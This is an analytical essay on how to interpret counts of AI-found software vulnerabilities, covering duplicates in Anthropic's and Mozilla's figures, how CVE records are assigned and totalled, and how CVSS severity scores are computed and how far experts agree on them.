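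The 271 figure is the better measure of what the model found, though it is still Mozilla's own count. Mozilla says it checks for duplicates of known issues, but it doesn't explain how it decides whether two new findings are the same bug. Still, a looser definition of a bug is unlikely to explain the size of the jump in monthly totals. Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Greater effort explains some of the increase, since Mozilla had built a system to run many searches at once and over 100 people contributed code.

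As a measure of Mythos Preview's output, 271 is slightly too low. Of the other 152 bugs fixed in April, outsiders had reported 41. Mozilla attributes roughly a third of the remaining 111 to Mythos Preview as well, which would bring the model's total for the month to about 308. (None of these figures is related to the 181 Firefox exploits that Anthropic reported from a separate test.)

### When a model repeats itself

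The word "duplicate" can mean that one finder reported a flaw twice, that the flaw was already known, or that two finders discovered it independently. Only the repeated report clearly inflates the finder's count of flaws. A model that rediscovers a known flaw may have shown skill, unless it drew on a description of the flaw in its training data. Two independent finders can both fairly claim a discovery.

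Anthropic's ledger shows how common duplicates can be. In September 2026, it had only two entries marked as duplicates. By November, it had 1,654 according to the text of VulnCheck's post, or 1,670 according to its table. VulnCheck reports this as 4.4% of all 37,966 candidates. But Anthropic applies the duplicate label to ledger entries, of which there were 7,349, so the more informative figure is between 22% and 23%.

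The rise in duplicates from two to more than 1,600 mostly shows that Claude found the same bugs more than once and that Anthropic was late to notice. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a ledger entry that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If an entry turns out to duplicate a known issue, Anthropic instead withdraws it or notes the match in the finding's details. VulnCheck therefore seems to be wrong to treat the increase as confirmation of its warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited.

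VulnCheck also finds it odd that Anthropic's true positive rate rose while duplicates accumulated. The two are compatible because a duplicate report of a real bug still counts as a true positive, so a model that reported one real flaw a thousand times would have a true positive rate of 100%.

Most of the repeats seem to have been in reports that Anthropic sent to maintainers without outside review. When Anthropic removed the repeats, the totals for these direct reports, for all reports and for acknowledgments fell, but the total for reports sent after outside review did not. The outside firms may have caught repeats before they reached maintainers, although new reports could also have hidden a small drop in that total.

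Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many repeats remain among the roughly 30,600 candidates that are not in the ledger. At the ledger's rate, there would be nearly 7,000. The figure could be lower, since candidates are supposed to be distinct, or higher, since Anthropic found many of the ledger's repeats only after reporting them and has presumably examined the other candidates less closely.

### Flaws that were already known

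The ledger is less informative about flaws that other people had found first. It had 419 withdrawn entries in November, but Anthropic also withdraws entries that were wrong or whose details it has edited, so the total is not a count of flaws that were already known.

Garrity found a more direct sign in September, when 18 of the findings whose details Anthropic had revealed turned out to have been fixed before Anthropic reported them. Some may have been fixed before Claude found them, in which case Claude rediscovered known bugs, perhaps by reading an old copy of the code. Others may have been fixed after Claude found them but before Anthropic sent the report, which would mean the discoveries were original and Anthropic was slow to pass them on. Comparing the date of the fix with the date of discovery would separate the two cases, but Garrity compares it with the date of the report.

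In an earlier post, Garrity mentions a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security company AISLE discovered and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. This too could be either case. The earlier fix matters for the people who use the software, because a late report of a repaired flaw doesn't make them safer, but it is weaker evidence about Claude's ability to find the flaw.

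### Flaws that several people find at once

Independent discoveries of the same flaw have become common as more people search the same software with AI. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained in May 2026 of "enormous duplication" on its security mailing list. *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (Help Net Security) quotes him as blaming different people who find the same things with the same tools. By November the kernel's developers had changed their rules. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that they now handle fixes for AI-found bugs in public because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day".

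Other projects report the same pattern. Lang (2026), who works on encryption software at Red Hat, describes independent groups reporting the same issue while it was still secret. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimates that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, get more than one report, but the invalid reports have so far all been "invalid in their own ways". If this holds elsewhere, a second report of the same flaw is some evidence that the flaw is real.

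Different finders' counts can't safely be added together because they may overlap. Anthropic's claimed total of more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities combined the findings of about 50 partners. If two partners found the same flaw in a library they both use, it would be counted twice unless Anthropic removed the duplicate.

Overlap also weakens the argument that a model can find what others can't. If several people find the same flaw in the same week, using tools that anyone can buy, their discovery is little evidence that any one model has special abilities. But if Mythos Preview found a flaw in March and public models found it only in October, the March discovery would still be evidence of a lead.

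The hashes in Anthropic's ledger could help settle such questions, since a published hash proves that Anthropic had the details of a flaw by the day the hash appeared. It can't prove an earlier date. The "date committed" beside each hash comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or published the hash. Because Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally and in bulk, the earliest date outsiders can confirm may be weeks or months after the discovery.

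## What the number of CVE records measures

Outsiders cannot read most of Anthropic's ledger, so people who want to test the company's claims usually turn to the public CVE list. Security companies and journalists also use the list's yearly total to judge whether AI is causing a sharp rise in new vulnerabilities. But a CVE record exists only because someone requested it and someone else granted it, and their reasons vary.

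### How a flaw gets a record

Anyone can ask for a CVE identifier. Under CVE Program rules, the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) with the most appropriate remit, usually the software's maker, decides first. Other CNAs include researchers, vulnerability databases and companies that run bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws). If a flaw is already public and the first CNA declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root decides whether it is a vulnerability and, if so, tells another CNA to assign the identifier. If the flaw is still secret and the first CNA says it isn't a vulnerability, the requester has to open a dispute.

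A CNA can reserve an identifier long before it publishes a record, so the number of reserved identifiers differs from the number of published records. A CNA must not assign an identifier to a flaw it intends to keep private, unless it expects the flaw to become public anyway. A company that fixes flaws in its own systems without disclosing them therefore adds nothing to the number of CVE records.

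The rules also cover how many records a group of flaws should get. The main test is that each flaw should have its own record if programmers could fix it independently of the others. If a buffer overflow happens only because of an earlier arithmetic error, the two count as one vulnerability. Products that contain the same faulty code share a record, but if two companies each wrote their own faulty version, each version should get its own.

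A CNA's uncertainty can raise or lower the count. It should assign one identifier if it can't tell whether two flaws are independently fixable, but two if it can't tell whether two products share code. Several of these rules are only recommendations, which allows practices such as Mozilla's grouped records for Firefox.

Anyone may dispute a published record. The CNA can merge the record with others, split it, or reject it, for example because it duplicates another record or describes no vulnerability. A record can also stay on the list with a "disputed" tag and an explanation.

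### The disputed record CVE-2020-19909

In July 2019 Jason Lee reported a bug in a curl option that sets how many seconds to wait before retrying a failed transfer. Curl multiplied the number by 1,000 to convert it to milliseconds, and a result too large for the space set aside for it wrapped round to a small number. Someone who asked for a delay of 18,446,744,073,709,552 seconds, or about 585 million years, would have waited 384 milliseconds. (Stenberg's account, *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023), gives the wait as 384 seconds, but a reader corrected the unit in a comment below it.) Stenberg told Lee that this was an ordinary bug, and curl released a fix that September.

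Four years later, on 22 August 2023, a CVE record for the same bug appeared. Curl's notice *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023) says nobody knows who filed it. Curl's developers learned of the record three days later from a message to their mailing list. By then the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds severity scores and other details to CVE records, had rated the bug 9.8 out of 10.

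Stenberg asked MITRE to reject the record. MITRE refused but tagged it as disputed. It argued that the overflow was a real weakness and could cause a denial of service, since curl might retry much more often than the user had requested. Stenberg had more success with the NVD, which cut its score to 3.3. The NVD had first scored the flaw as a network attack that would do serious damage of every kind, and it now scored it as one that let a local user cause a minor disruption. In *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023), Stenberg quotes the NVD's explanation that it assumes the worst case when information is missing.

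MITRE's argument leaves out who the attacker would be. The person who chooses the delay is normally the one running curl, and that person can already start as many transfers as they like. Stenberg was right to call this an ordinary bug, judging by what an attacker would gain. But the record is still on the CVE list, so a simple count of published records includes it. The year it is counted under depends on the counting method, because curl fixed the bug in 2019, the identifier contains 2020, and the record was published in 2023.

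Stenberg responded by starting the process of making curl a CNA, so that the project would decide first on future requests. As a result, the reporter in the later dispute over certificate names had to appeal curl's refusal.

### Four kinds of bias

Two people who maintained vulnerability databases had described these problems a decade earlier. Christey and Martin (2013), in *Buying Into the Bias*, distinguish four kinds of bias in vulnerability statistics:

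- Selection bias comes from what people choose to examine. In August 2008, one researcher used a simple method to look for flaws in how programs handle symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. That search alone caused a large spike in the number of such flaws disclosed.
- Publication bias comes from what people choose to reveal. A prominent researcher who had disclosed many flaws in industrial control systems began keeping the details private, to give a new business a competitive advantage. Christey and Martin expected others to misread the resulting change in the totals.
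- Abstraction bias comes from how people divide flaws into entries. One database may give ten vulnerabilities a single identifier, while another gives them ten.
- Measurement bias comes from mistakes in checking or rating a flaw. Databases often give a vague report the worst possible score, as the NVD later did with curl's retry delay.

Counts of Anthropic's findings are open to the same biases, starting with Anthropic's choice of which open-source projects to scan.

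### Why the total grows

In *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean*, Martin, writing as Jericho (2026), compares the 48,175 CVE records published in 2025 with the 44,146 vulnerabilities that VulnDB, a rival database, tracked that year. He concludes that at least 4,000 of the records did not represent distinct vulnerabilities. That doesn't quite follow. As he notes, some of the records describe flaws disclosed in earlier years, and those may well be distinct, so the true number could be smaller. It could also be larger, because VulnDB lists vulnerabilities that have no CVE record. Martin wrote the piece for Flashpoint, the company behind VulnDB, which benefits if the CVE list looks unreliable.

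Some of the surplus comes from what Jericho calls "farming". An amateur programmer may publish several versions of one small web program that differ little except in appearance. A researcher who finds a flaw in one can request a separate identifier for each version, although the rules say that products with the same faulty code should share one. Jericho says MITRE does not check for this. The researcher's reward is often professional recognition. A member of the Linux kernel's security list, commenting on Stenberg's 2023 post, joked that CVE stood for "Curriculum Vitae Enhancer". The commenter guessed that only a quarter to a third of records were really about security.

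The number of CVE records also depends on how many CNAs there are and how active they are. Patchstack and Wordfence, two companies that specialise in the website software WordPress, became CNAs in 2021. Mondoo's *State of Vulnerabilities 2026* attributes 10,474 records, or 21.7% of the total, to WordPress-focused CNAs, compared with 1,976 for Microsoft, Google and Apple combined. Nearly all the WordPress records concern plug-ins, the add-ons that website owners install, and only seven concern WordPress itself. These counts do not show that WordPress is five times less secure than the three companies' products.

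The number of published records falls when a CNA slows down. It was 25% lower in November 2025 than a year earlier (Gooding, 2025, *November CVEs Fell 25% YoY, Driven by Slowdowns at Major CNAs*). One cause was an internal migration at Patchstack.

Much of the growth in CVE records in early 2026 came from cataloguing flaws that were already public. GitHub published 785 records in the first four months of 2025 and 4,313 in the same months of 2026 (Gamblin, 2026, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*). GitHub had begun assigning CVE identifiers to old advisories that previously had only GitHub identifiers. VulnCheck went from 26 records to 837 because it assigns identifiers to vulnerabilities that no other CVE Numbering Authority has claimed. These records count towards the total that VulnCheck compares with Anthropic's findings.

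### The Linux kernel's policy

The Linux kernel's developers became a CNA in February 2024, partly because they objected to how other organisations had assigned identifiers to their code. *CVEs*, the project's policy document, states that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and that this is often not evident when the bug is fixed. The kernel's CVE team is therefore "overly cautious" and assigns an identifier to any bug fix that it identifies as a potential security matter, normally only after the fix has reached a stable version of the kernel.

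Only some kernel fixes get a CVE record. *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned* (Jones, 2024) describes how the three members of the team, including Jones, reviewed every change to the stable versions and voted on it. A change with three votes got an identifier, and one with two votes got a second review and a discussion. In the first few months they reviewed 16,514 changes and assigned 863 identifiers, a rate of about 5%. A fix for a crash or a memory error would usually qualify, but a fix for a broken indicator light would not.

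Jones argues that the kernel team can't limit its CVE records to serious flaws because it doesn't know how people use the kernel. The same bug may be unreachable on one device and easy to exploit on another. This is a reasonable policy for users who want to know about every possible risk, but it makes the kernel's count hard to compare with curl's, because the kernel team records problems even when nobody has established that they can be exploited, while curl rejects those it considers too improbable.

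The policy also added records for many old bugs. When the team assigned its 10,000th identifier, team member Greg Kroah-Hartman broke the total down by the year each bug was fixed. The team had rejected 254 of the identifiers. Of the rest, 4,256 of 9,746 (44%) were for bugs fixed in 2023 or earlier, before the kernel had its own CNA.

Even the kernel's rank is uncertain. LWN's *Kroah-Hartman* quotes Kroah-Hartman as saying that the kernel project issued more records than anyone else in 2025, but Jericho ranks it third, behind Patchstack and another vulnerability database, VulDB.

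### The totals for 2024 to 2026

Several organisations publish yearly totals, and none of the main ones counts reserved identifiers. For 2025, the security company Zafran gives 46,407 published records, about 1,800 fewer than Jericho. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a third figure, 48,150, from the tracking site CVE.ICU. The totals may differ because only some analysts include rejected records. For 2026, the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock sorts records by publication date, as Gamblin does.

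| Period | Published CVE records | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40,009 | Zafran |
| 2025 | 46,407 | Zafran |
| 2025 | 48,150 | CVE.ICU, cited by Cornelißen |
| 2025 | 48,175 | Jericho |
| January to April 2026 | 20,293 | Gamblin |
| January to August 2026 | 57,883 | Zero Day Clock |
| 2026, as reported on 9 November | 93,450 | VulnCheck |
| 2026, as of 13 November | 100,222 | VulnCheck, cited by Cornelißen |
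| 2026, as of 14 November | 97,664 | CVE.ICU, cited by Cornelißen |

VulnCheck's two figures for November are four days apart but differ by 6,772. Between the end of August and 9 November, the totals imply about 500 new records a day, so four days should have added roughly 2,000. The rest of the gap presumably reflects a different cut-off or counting method, though neither figure comes with an explanation. Still, all the 2026 totals support the conclusion that the number of records roughly doubled in a year.

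How much of this is due to AI is harder to establish. Gamblin wrote in May that 2026 was "not a vulnerability explosion" and put the early growth down mainly to GitHub and VulnCheck. That explanation fits the spring better than the summer. He expected GitHub's backlog to run out eventually, and his revised forecast was 65,632 records for the whole year, which the actual total passed with months to spare. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, and that they see AI measurably changing the pace of discovery. (Google counts differently too, since Gamblin has only 4,283 published records for January.)

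Cornelißen reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck goes further, saying AI accounts for "a majority of what we're seeing". He may well be right about the summer and autumn, when the number of records grew too fast for the causes Gamblin identified in spring to be an obvious explanation. But nobody has published a breakdown that separates new discoveries made with AI from old flaws that have only now received a record.

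### What the NVD stopped analysing

The growth in records has also reduced the checking that happens after publication. The NVD used to try to analyse every CVE record, adding a severity score and a list of affected products. It processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. On 15 April 2026 its operator, the US standards agency NIST (2026), announced that it would no longer try to analyse every record.

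According to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026), the NVD now prioritises flaws listed as exploited in a US government catalogue, flaws that affect federal systems, and flaws in software that the government classes as critical. Every other record still appears in the database, labelled "Lowest Priority". NIST also moved its backlog of records from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, though it may return to some of them.

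Two other changes affect all records. The NVD no longer routinely adds its own score when a CNA has already scored a flaw, and it reanalyses a changed record only when it knows that the change matters. Users can ask for an exception in either case.

The changes make it harder to say what the total consists of, though they don't affect the number of records. More records now depend on the judgement of whoever issued them, and software makers and security companies can both gain from a particular rating. The curl case suggests that this is not entirely a loss, since the NVD's independent score was much less accurate than the maintainers' own judgement.

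### Attributing records to Anthropic

At the launch of Glasswing in April 2026, Garrity could tie only one CVE record to the programme, CVE-2026-4747, which Anthropic had named in its report. VulnCheck's count of records credited to Anthropic's researchers had reached 40 by early May, according to Gamblin, and 442 by 9 November. The 442 includes any record that VulnCheck can attribute to Anthropic, not just those from Glasswing, so it doesn't measure the same thing as Garrity's count of one.

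VulnCheck correctly calculates that the 442 records are about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in 2026, but that percentage depends as much on what the total includes as on Anthropic's work. The total includes thousands of records for WordPress plug-ins, old advisories and kernel bugs recorded as a precaution. The same 442 would equal 22% of the records Microsoft, Google and Apple together issued in 2025, though that comparison is no fairer.

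The 442 is also too low as a count of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic's models have found, for at least four reasons.

Some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing anything. Others publish only a GitHub advisory, which VulnCheck's figure does not include. Anthropic's dashboard lists more than twice as many of these advisories as CVE records.

Other flaws are still secret. Flaws that Anthropic reported after 11 August were still within their 90-day disclosure period on 9 November, unless the maintainer had released a fix. Anthropic's policy also allows a 14-day extension if a maintainer is making progress, and Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a fix before publishing full technical details. Garrity complains that the policy elsewhere promises details after 90 days or a fix, whichever comes first. Under either version, a model's discoveries can take months to appear in the CVE list.

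Even when a CVE record exists, it may not name who found the bug or the tool they used. For example, a search for Claude misses the 271 bugs in Mozilla's grouped records. In June, Garrity found that Anthropic's own ledger gave CVE identifiers for only 14 of the 27 findings it listed as fixed, although all 27 had one. These omissions may help explain why VulnCheck found nearly twice as many CVE records as Anthropic's dashboard lists, though VulnCheck's wider scope probably accounts for some of the difference.

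Glasswing's partners can repair their own systems in private. Under the CVE rules, a CVE Numbering Authority should publish a flaw that could cause significant harm or that requires other people to act. If a company finds a minor flaw in software that runs only on its own servers, it can fix the problem for all its customers at once and does not have to tell anyone. Some of the bugs Cloudflare found may therefore never have a public record.

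Smaller errors inflate the count, because one finding can have several CVE records and a kernel record may describe a bug that nobody could exploit, but they are unlikely to cancel out the omissions. The 442 is best read as an approximate minimum for the number of Anthropic's discoveries that have reached the CVE list. Its advantage over Anthropic's 37,966 candidates is that outsiders can look up each record, see which software it affects and often examine the fix. They can use the records to confirm that Claude finds real flaws in widely used software and to track how many of Anthropic's private claims become public, but not to show that the remaining claims are false.

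*The Mythos Hype Index* (Kjoelen, 2026) was an early attempt to use CVE records as a test of AI, and it shows the danger of doing so. The index combined the growth in CVE records with the share that credit a language model, and a higher score means that predictions of an AI-driven surge look more overstated. On 12 May it stood at 94 out of 100, with fewer than 200 records crediting a language model. Kjoelen, the chief information security officer at the security company Barracuda, acknowledged that publication might be slow and crediting incomplete, and promised to keep watching.

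But the test came only five weeks after Glasswing's launch, too soon for most of the flaws to have become public. Four weeks later, by Garrity's count, only ten of Anthropic's unpublished findings had passed their 90-day deadline. Kjoelen had estimated in January that there would be 55,000 to 60,000 CVE records in 2026, and by the end of August there were already 57,883.

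## How CVSS severity is computed and how far assessors agree

A count of CVE records gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a disastrous one. Anthropic's best-known claims cover only serious flaws: more than 500 of high severity in February 2026, and more than ten thousand of high or critical severity in May. "High" and "critical" have standard meanings in CVSS, which uses a fixed formula to turn eight judgements about a flaw into a score. Assessors can disagree about those judgements. For one flaw, changing three assumptions about how an attack would work changes four of the judgements and raises the score from 5.5 to 9.8.

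### The eight metrics

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) has maintained CVSS since 2005. Version 3.1, released in 2019, rates a flaw mainly by its base score, which is supposed to be the same for every user and not change over time. An assessor computes the score by answering eight questions, called metrics. FIRST gives most of the answers a fixed weight.

| Metric | What the assessor decides | Answers and weights |
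|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether somebody else has to do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
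| Scope (S) | Whether the damage spreads beyond what the flawed component controls | Unchanged or Changed (no weight) |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much secret information the attacker can read | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much the attacker can alter | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can put the software out of action | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

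"Adjacent" means the attacker must be, for example, on the same local network or within Bluetooth range. The scope changes if, say, a program inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) can use the flaw to read files on the real computer that hosts it.

Assessors should count only what the attacker gains from the flaw. If an attacker could already read a file and the flaw also lets them change it, the flaw affects the file's integrity, not its confidentiality. Comparing what the attacker could do before and after the attack also exposes reports with invented preconditions.

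The base score does not reflect how rare the conditions for an attack are. If an attack works only when the software is configured in a particular way, the assessor should assume that it is, provided the configuration is reasonable. Curl's maintainers, by contrast, rate a flaw "low" when it is very hard or unlikely to trigger. A flaw that almost no curl user could encounter might therefore be "low" to the maintainers and High under CVSS, even if both applied their own rules correctly.

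### From eight answers to a score

The assessor puts the weights into two formulas, one for the damage and one for the ease of attack. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets out the same formulas as FIRST. For a flaw with unchanged scope, there are four steps:

1. Combine the three kinds of damage: ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A).
2. Scale the result: Impact = 6.42 × ISS.
3. Multiply the other four weights: Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.
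4. Add Impact and Exploitability, cap the sum at 10 and round it up to one decimal place. If Impact is zero, the score is 0.

Step 1 gives less weight to each additional kind of damage. A total loss of availability alone gives an ISS of 0.56. Adding a total loss of integrity raises it to about 0.81, and adding a total loss of confidentiality raises it to about 0.91.

If the scope changes, the formula for Impact becomes 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15. The weights for low and high privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.50, and the assessor multiplies the sum in step 4 by 1.08 before capping it.

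Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical. The labels are optional, and FIRST intended them to help prioritize fixes.

CVSS rounds scores up, which can move a vulnerability into a higher severity band. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) lists the most common combinations of answers among the 73,446 CVE records that the NVD had scored with version 3.1 as of January 2021. Two of these combinations give a sum of 6.92, which CVSS rounds up to 7.0. The 638 records with those combinations were therefore rated High, whereas ordinary rounding would have given 6.9, a Medium score.

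### One overflow, four scores

The photo viewer used earlier to illustrate duplicate reports has a typical memory flaw, in which an overlong title overflows its buffer. Suppose that a tester has made a photo that crashes the viewer and has shown nothing more. An assessor could reach any of these four scores, depending on what they assume about the attack and about where the code runs:

| Reading | Attack Vector | User Interaction | Confidentiality and Integrity | Impact + Exploitability | Score |
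|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The viewer crashes when a user opens the photo | Local | Required | None | 3.60 + 1.83 = 5.43 | 5.5, Medium |
| The attacker can also run code | Local | Required | High | 5.87 + 1.83 = 7.71 | 7.8, High |
| The flawed code receives the photo over a network | Network | Required | High | 5.87 + 2.84 = 8.71 | 8.8, High |
| Nobody has to open the photo | Network | None | High | 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76 | 9.8, Critical |

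The other four answers are always Low for Attack Complexity, None for Privileges Required, Unchanged for Scope and High for Availability. Assessors write the eight answers in a shorthand called a vector, where AV:L, for example, means that Attack Vector is Local.

In the first reading, the vulnerability affects only availability. ISS is 0.56, so Impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.83.

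In the second reading, the assessor assumes that an attacker could use the overflow to run their own code, and so read, change or destroy whatever the user can. ISS rises to 1 − 0.44³ = 0.915 and Impact to 5.87. In the third reading, the attack vector weight rises from 0.55 to 0.85, which raises Exploitability to 2.84. In the fourth, the user interaction weight rises from 0.62 to 0.85, which raises Exploitability to 3.89, the highest value possible when the scope is unchanged.

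The four vectors are common, accounting for 19,762 records, or 27% of the total, in the NVD data from January 2021, though many of those flaws don't involve files. The vector that scores 9.8 was the most common in the data, with 9,979 records.

Whether the flaw counts as Local or Network depends on which program contains it, as well as on how the photo reaches the victim. According to FIRST's *User Guide* (2019), a flaw in a program that opens documents should normally count as Local, even if the victim downloaded the malicious document from a website. It counts as Network if the flawed code is part of the program that receives the data, such as a web browser. The third reading would therefore fit a browser that contained the flawed code, but not an ordinary photo viewer. The fourth would fit a website that automatically shrinks photos its visitors upload.

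Libraries are harder to score because their developers can't know how other programmers will use them. FIRST advises assuming the reasonable worst case. For an image library, that means assuming that the program using it runs with high privileges and opens photos from strangers on a network. The makers of each product that includes the library should then work out their own score, which may be lower. The same flaw can correctly score 9.8 in a library, 7.8 in a photo viewer and 0 in a program that never calls the faulty function.

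Whether a crash could be turned into running code is more a matter of judgement. FIRST describes the base score as a reasonable worst case, but also tells assessors to include only damage they are confident an attacker could achieve. An assessor who has only a crash could follow the second instruction and score it 5.5. Another, who has seen many overflows turn into working attacks, could be just as confident of 7.8. Ivanti's engineers took the first assessor's cautious view of an overflow in their VPN appliances, but the flaw ended up with a score of 9.0. Assuming the worst would have been right, although it would have overstated what anyone knew at the time.

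Other answers are debatable too. A total loss of availability means the attacker can lock users out completely, but someone whose photo viewer crashes can usually restart it. If the assessor rates availability Low instead, the first reading scores 3.3, and the possible scores then range from Low to Critical. If the assessor expects code execution but thinks it depends on conditions the attacker can't control, the second reading's score falls from 7.8 to 7.0, which is still High only because CVSS rounds scores up.

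A bug that only causes a crash can also be rated High. It scores 7.5 if an attacker can trigger the crash over a network without anyone else having to act. The curl project usually wouldn't count such a crash as a vulnerability.

### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST released CVSS version 4.0 in November 2023. The specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), splits the old Attack Complexity metric in two. Attack Complexity now covers only the defences an attacker has to defeat. A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers other conditions, such as having to win a race between two operations or intercept the victim's network traffic.

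This matters for overflows because many systems randomise where a program's data sits in memory, so that an attacker can't predict what an overflow will overwrite. Version 4.0 explicitly rates an attack as High complexity if the attacker has to get round this defence. But the assessor still has to decide whether the overflow allows code execution.

Version 4.0 gives User Interaction three possible values instead of two. "Passive" covers ordinary actions by the victim, such as viewing a web page that an attacker has altered. "Active" covers deliberate steps, such as importing a file in a particular way or dismissing a security warning. Version 4.0 also replaces Scope with separate ratings for damage to the flawed system and damage to other systems.

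CVSS v4.0 also dropped the weights and formulas. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 sets, which experts then compared and ranked. The ranking of the sets now determines the score.

Version 4.0 has labels that show what a score includes. CVSS-B means the base metrics alone. CVSS-BT adds threat information, such as whether attackers are already using the flaw. CVSS-BE instead adds the circumstances of a particular user, and CVSS-BTE includes all three. If an assessor leaves out the threat information or the user's circumstances, the calculation uses the worst case for whatever is missing.

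### Is severity the same as risk?

Critics often complain that people treat the CVSS base score as a measure of danger. A flaw may score 9.8 even if hardly anyone uses the program or no attacker has ever tried to exploit the flaw. The score also leaves out how many customers a product has, how much money a breach would cost and whether lives depend on the system.

FIRST agrees, and when it revised the system in 2019, it added a warning against using the base score alone to assess risk. It says users should adjust the score themselves. Version 3.1 has optional "temporal" metrics for this, which multiply the base score by up to three further weights. One weight is 0.91 if nobody has written an exploit, and another is 0.95 if the software's maker has released a fix. When both apply, the second reading of the photo viewer gives 7.8 × 0.91 × 0.95 = 6.74, which rounds up to 6.8 and moves the flaw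 from High to Medium.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends such adjustments, but published scores rarely include them. FIRST notes that organisations typically publish only the base metrics, and in 2024 the NVD supplied neither temporal scores nor scores adapted to particular users.

Some rules encourage the practice that FIRST warns against. FIRST's own guide mentions that shops that accept payment cards must show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more. *Prioritizing patching*, from the security company Sophos, sensibly separates problems with the idea of CVSS from problems with how organisations use it. Confusing severity with risk is mostly a problem of use, but it still affects headline counts, which leave readers to assume that a "critical" flaw is one that attackers are likely to use.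 Whether high scores predict attacks is a separate, empirical question.

### Where the weights come from

Jonathan Spring, then a vulnerability researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and four colleagues criticised the formula itself in *Time to Change the CVSS?*, a 2021 article that Mell and colleagues summarise. The article argues that the answers to each metric can only be ranked. An attack over a network is worse than one that requires the attacker to be nearby, but nothing shows that the right weights are 0.85 and 0.62, or that multiplying them by a weight for user interaction makes sense. Spring and his colleagues compared this to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6". Others have asked why the formula contains a term raised to the 15th power.

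Version 3.0 also used that term in the formula that adapts a score to a particular user's systems, where it could lower the score as the damage increased. In an example from FIRST, raising the damage to confidentiality from Low to High reduced the score from 5.6 to 5.5. FIRST corrected this in version 3.1 by lowering the exponent to 13 in that formula and adding a constant. It chose the constant that fixed every such case while changing the fewest other scores, and kept the 15th power in the base formula.

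FIRST replies that the weights were never meant to have meaning on their own. Members of the working group that maintains CVSS took a set of real vulnerabilities, chose metric values for each and rated its severity. The consulting firm Deloitte & Touche then adjusted the formula until its scores came close to those ratings. No formula matched them all, so the group accepted scores up to 0.5 points outside the intended band. FIRST says that a combination of metric values the experts considered High may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3, and so may appear as Medium or Critical.

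FIRST did not publish enough data for anyone to repeat this exercise, so Mell and colleagues ran a new test with twelve volunteers from the same working group. They chose the 66 combinations of answers that covered 90% of the NVD's records. A program showed each volunteer two combinations at a time and asked whether one was more severe, much more severe, or equally severe. Volunteers were told to rely on personal opinion and not on existing scores. They took 3.5 hours on average. Mell and colleagues merged the twelve rankings by a voting procedure, then looked for the scores closest to CVSS that fitted the merged ranking.

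The official scores differed from those based on the experts' ranking by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. Only one of the 66 combinations fell in the wrong severity band. Its official score was 6.8, just below High, but its score based on the ranking was 7.2.

This is good evidence that the formula reproduces its maintainers' opinions, at least for common kinds of flaw. Nobody has tested the other 2,430 combinations that give a score above zero. All twelve volunteers belonged to the group responsible for CVSS and are named as authors of the study. One of them was Spring, so the study is harder to dismiss as a defence by people who had ignored the criticism. The study can't show that flaws with higher scores do more harm, because it only compares expert opinion with a formula derived from expert opinion. The same limit applies to version 4.0, which replaces the weights and uses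 expert rankings more openly.

Mell and colleagues accept that the CVSS arithmetic is mostly mathematically invalid, and defend it only as a way to rank flaws. An average CVSS score therefore means little, since a flaw that scores 8 is not twice as bad as one that scores 4. A count of flaws above 7.0 is easier to defend because it depends only on the ranking and a cut-off.

### How far experts agree

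The experts disagreed a good deal, which the merged ranking doesn't show. On average, two of the twelve experts gave different answers for 22.5% of the pairs of combinations. For 14.4% of the pairs, they gave opposite answers, each choosing the combination that the other thought less severe. In the remaining disagreements, one expert saw a difference and the other saw none.

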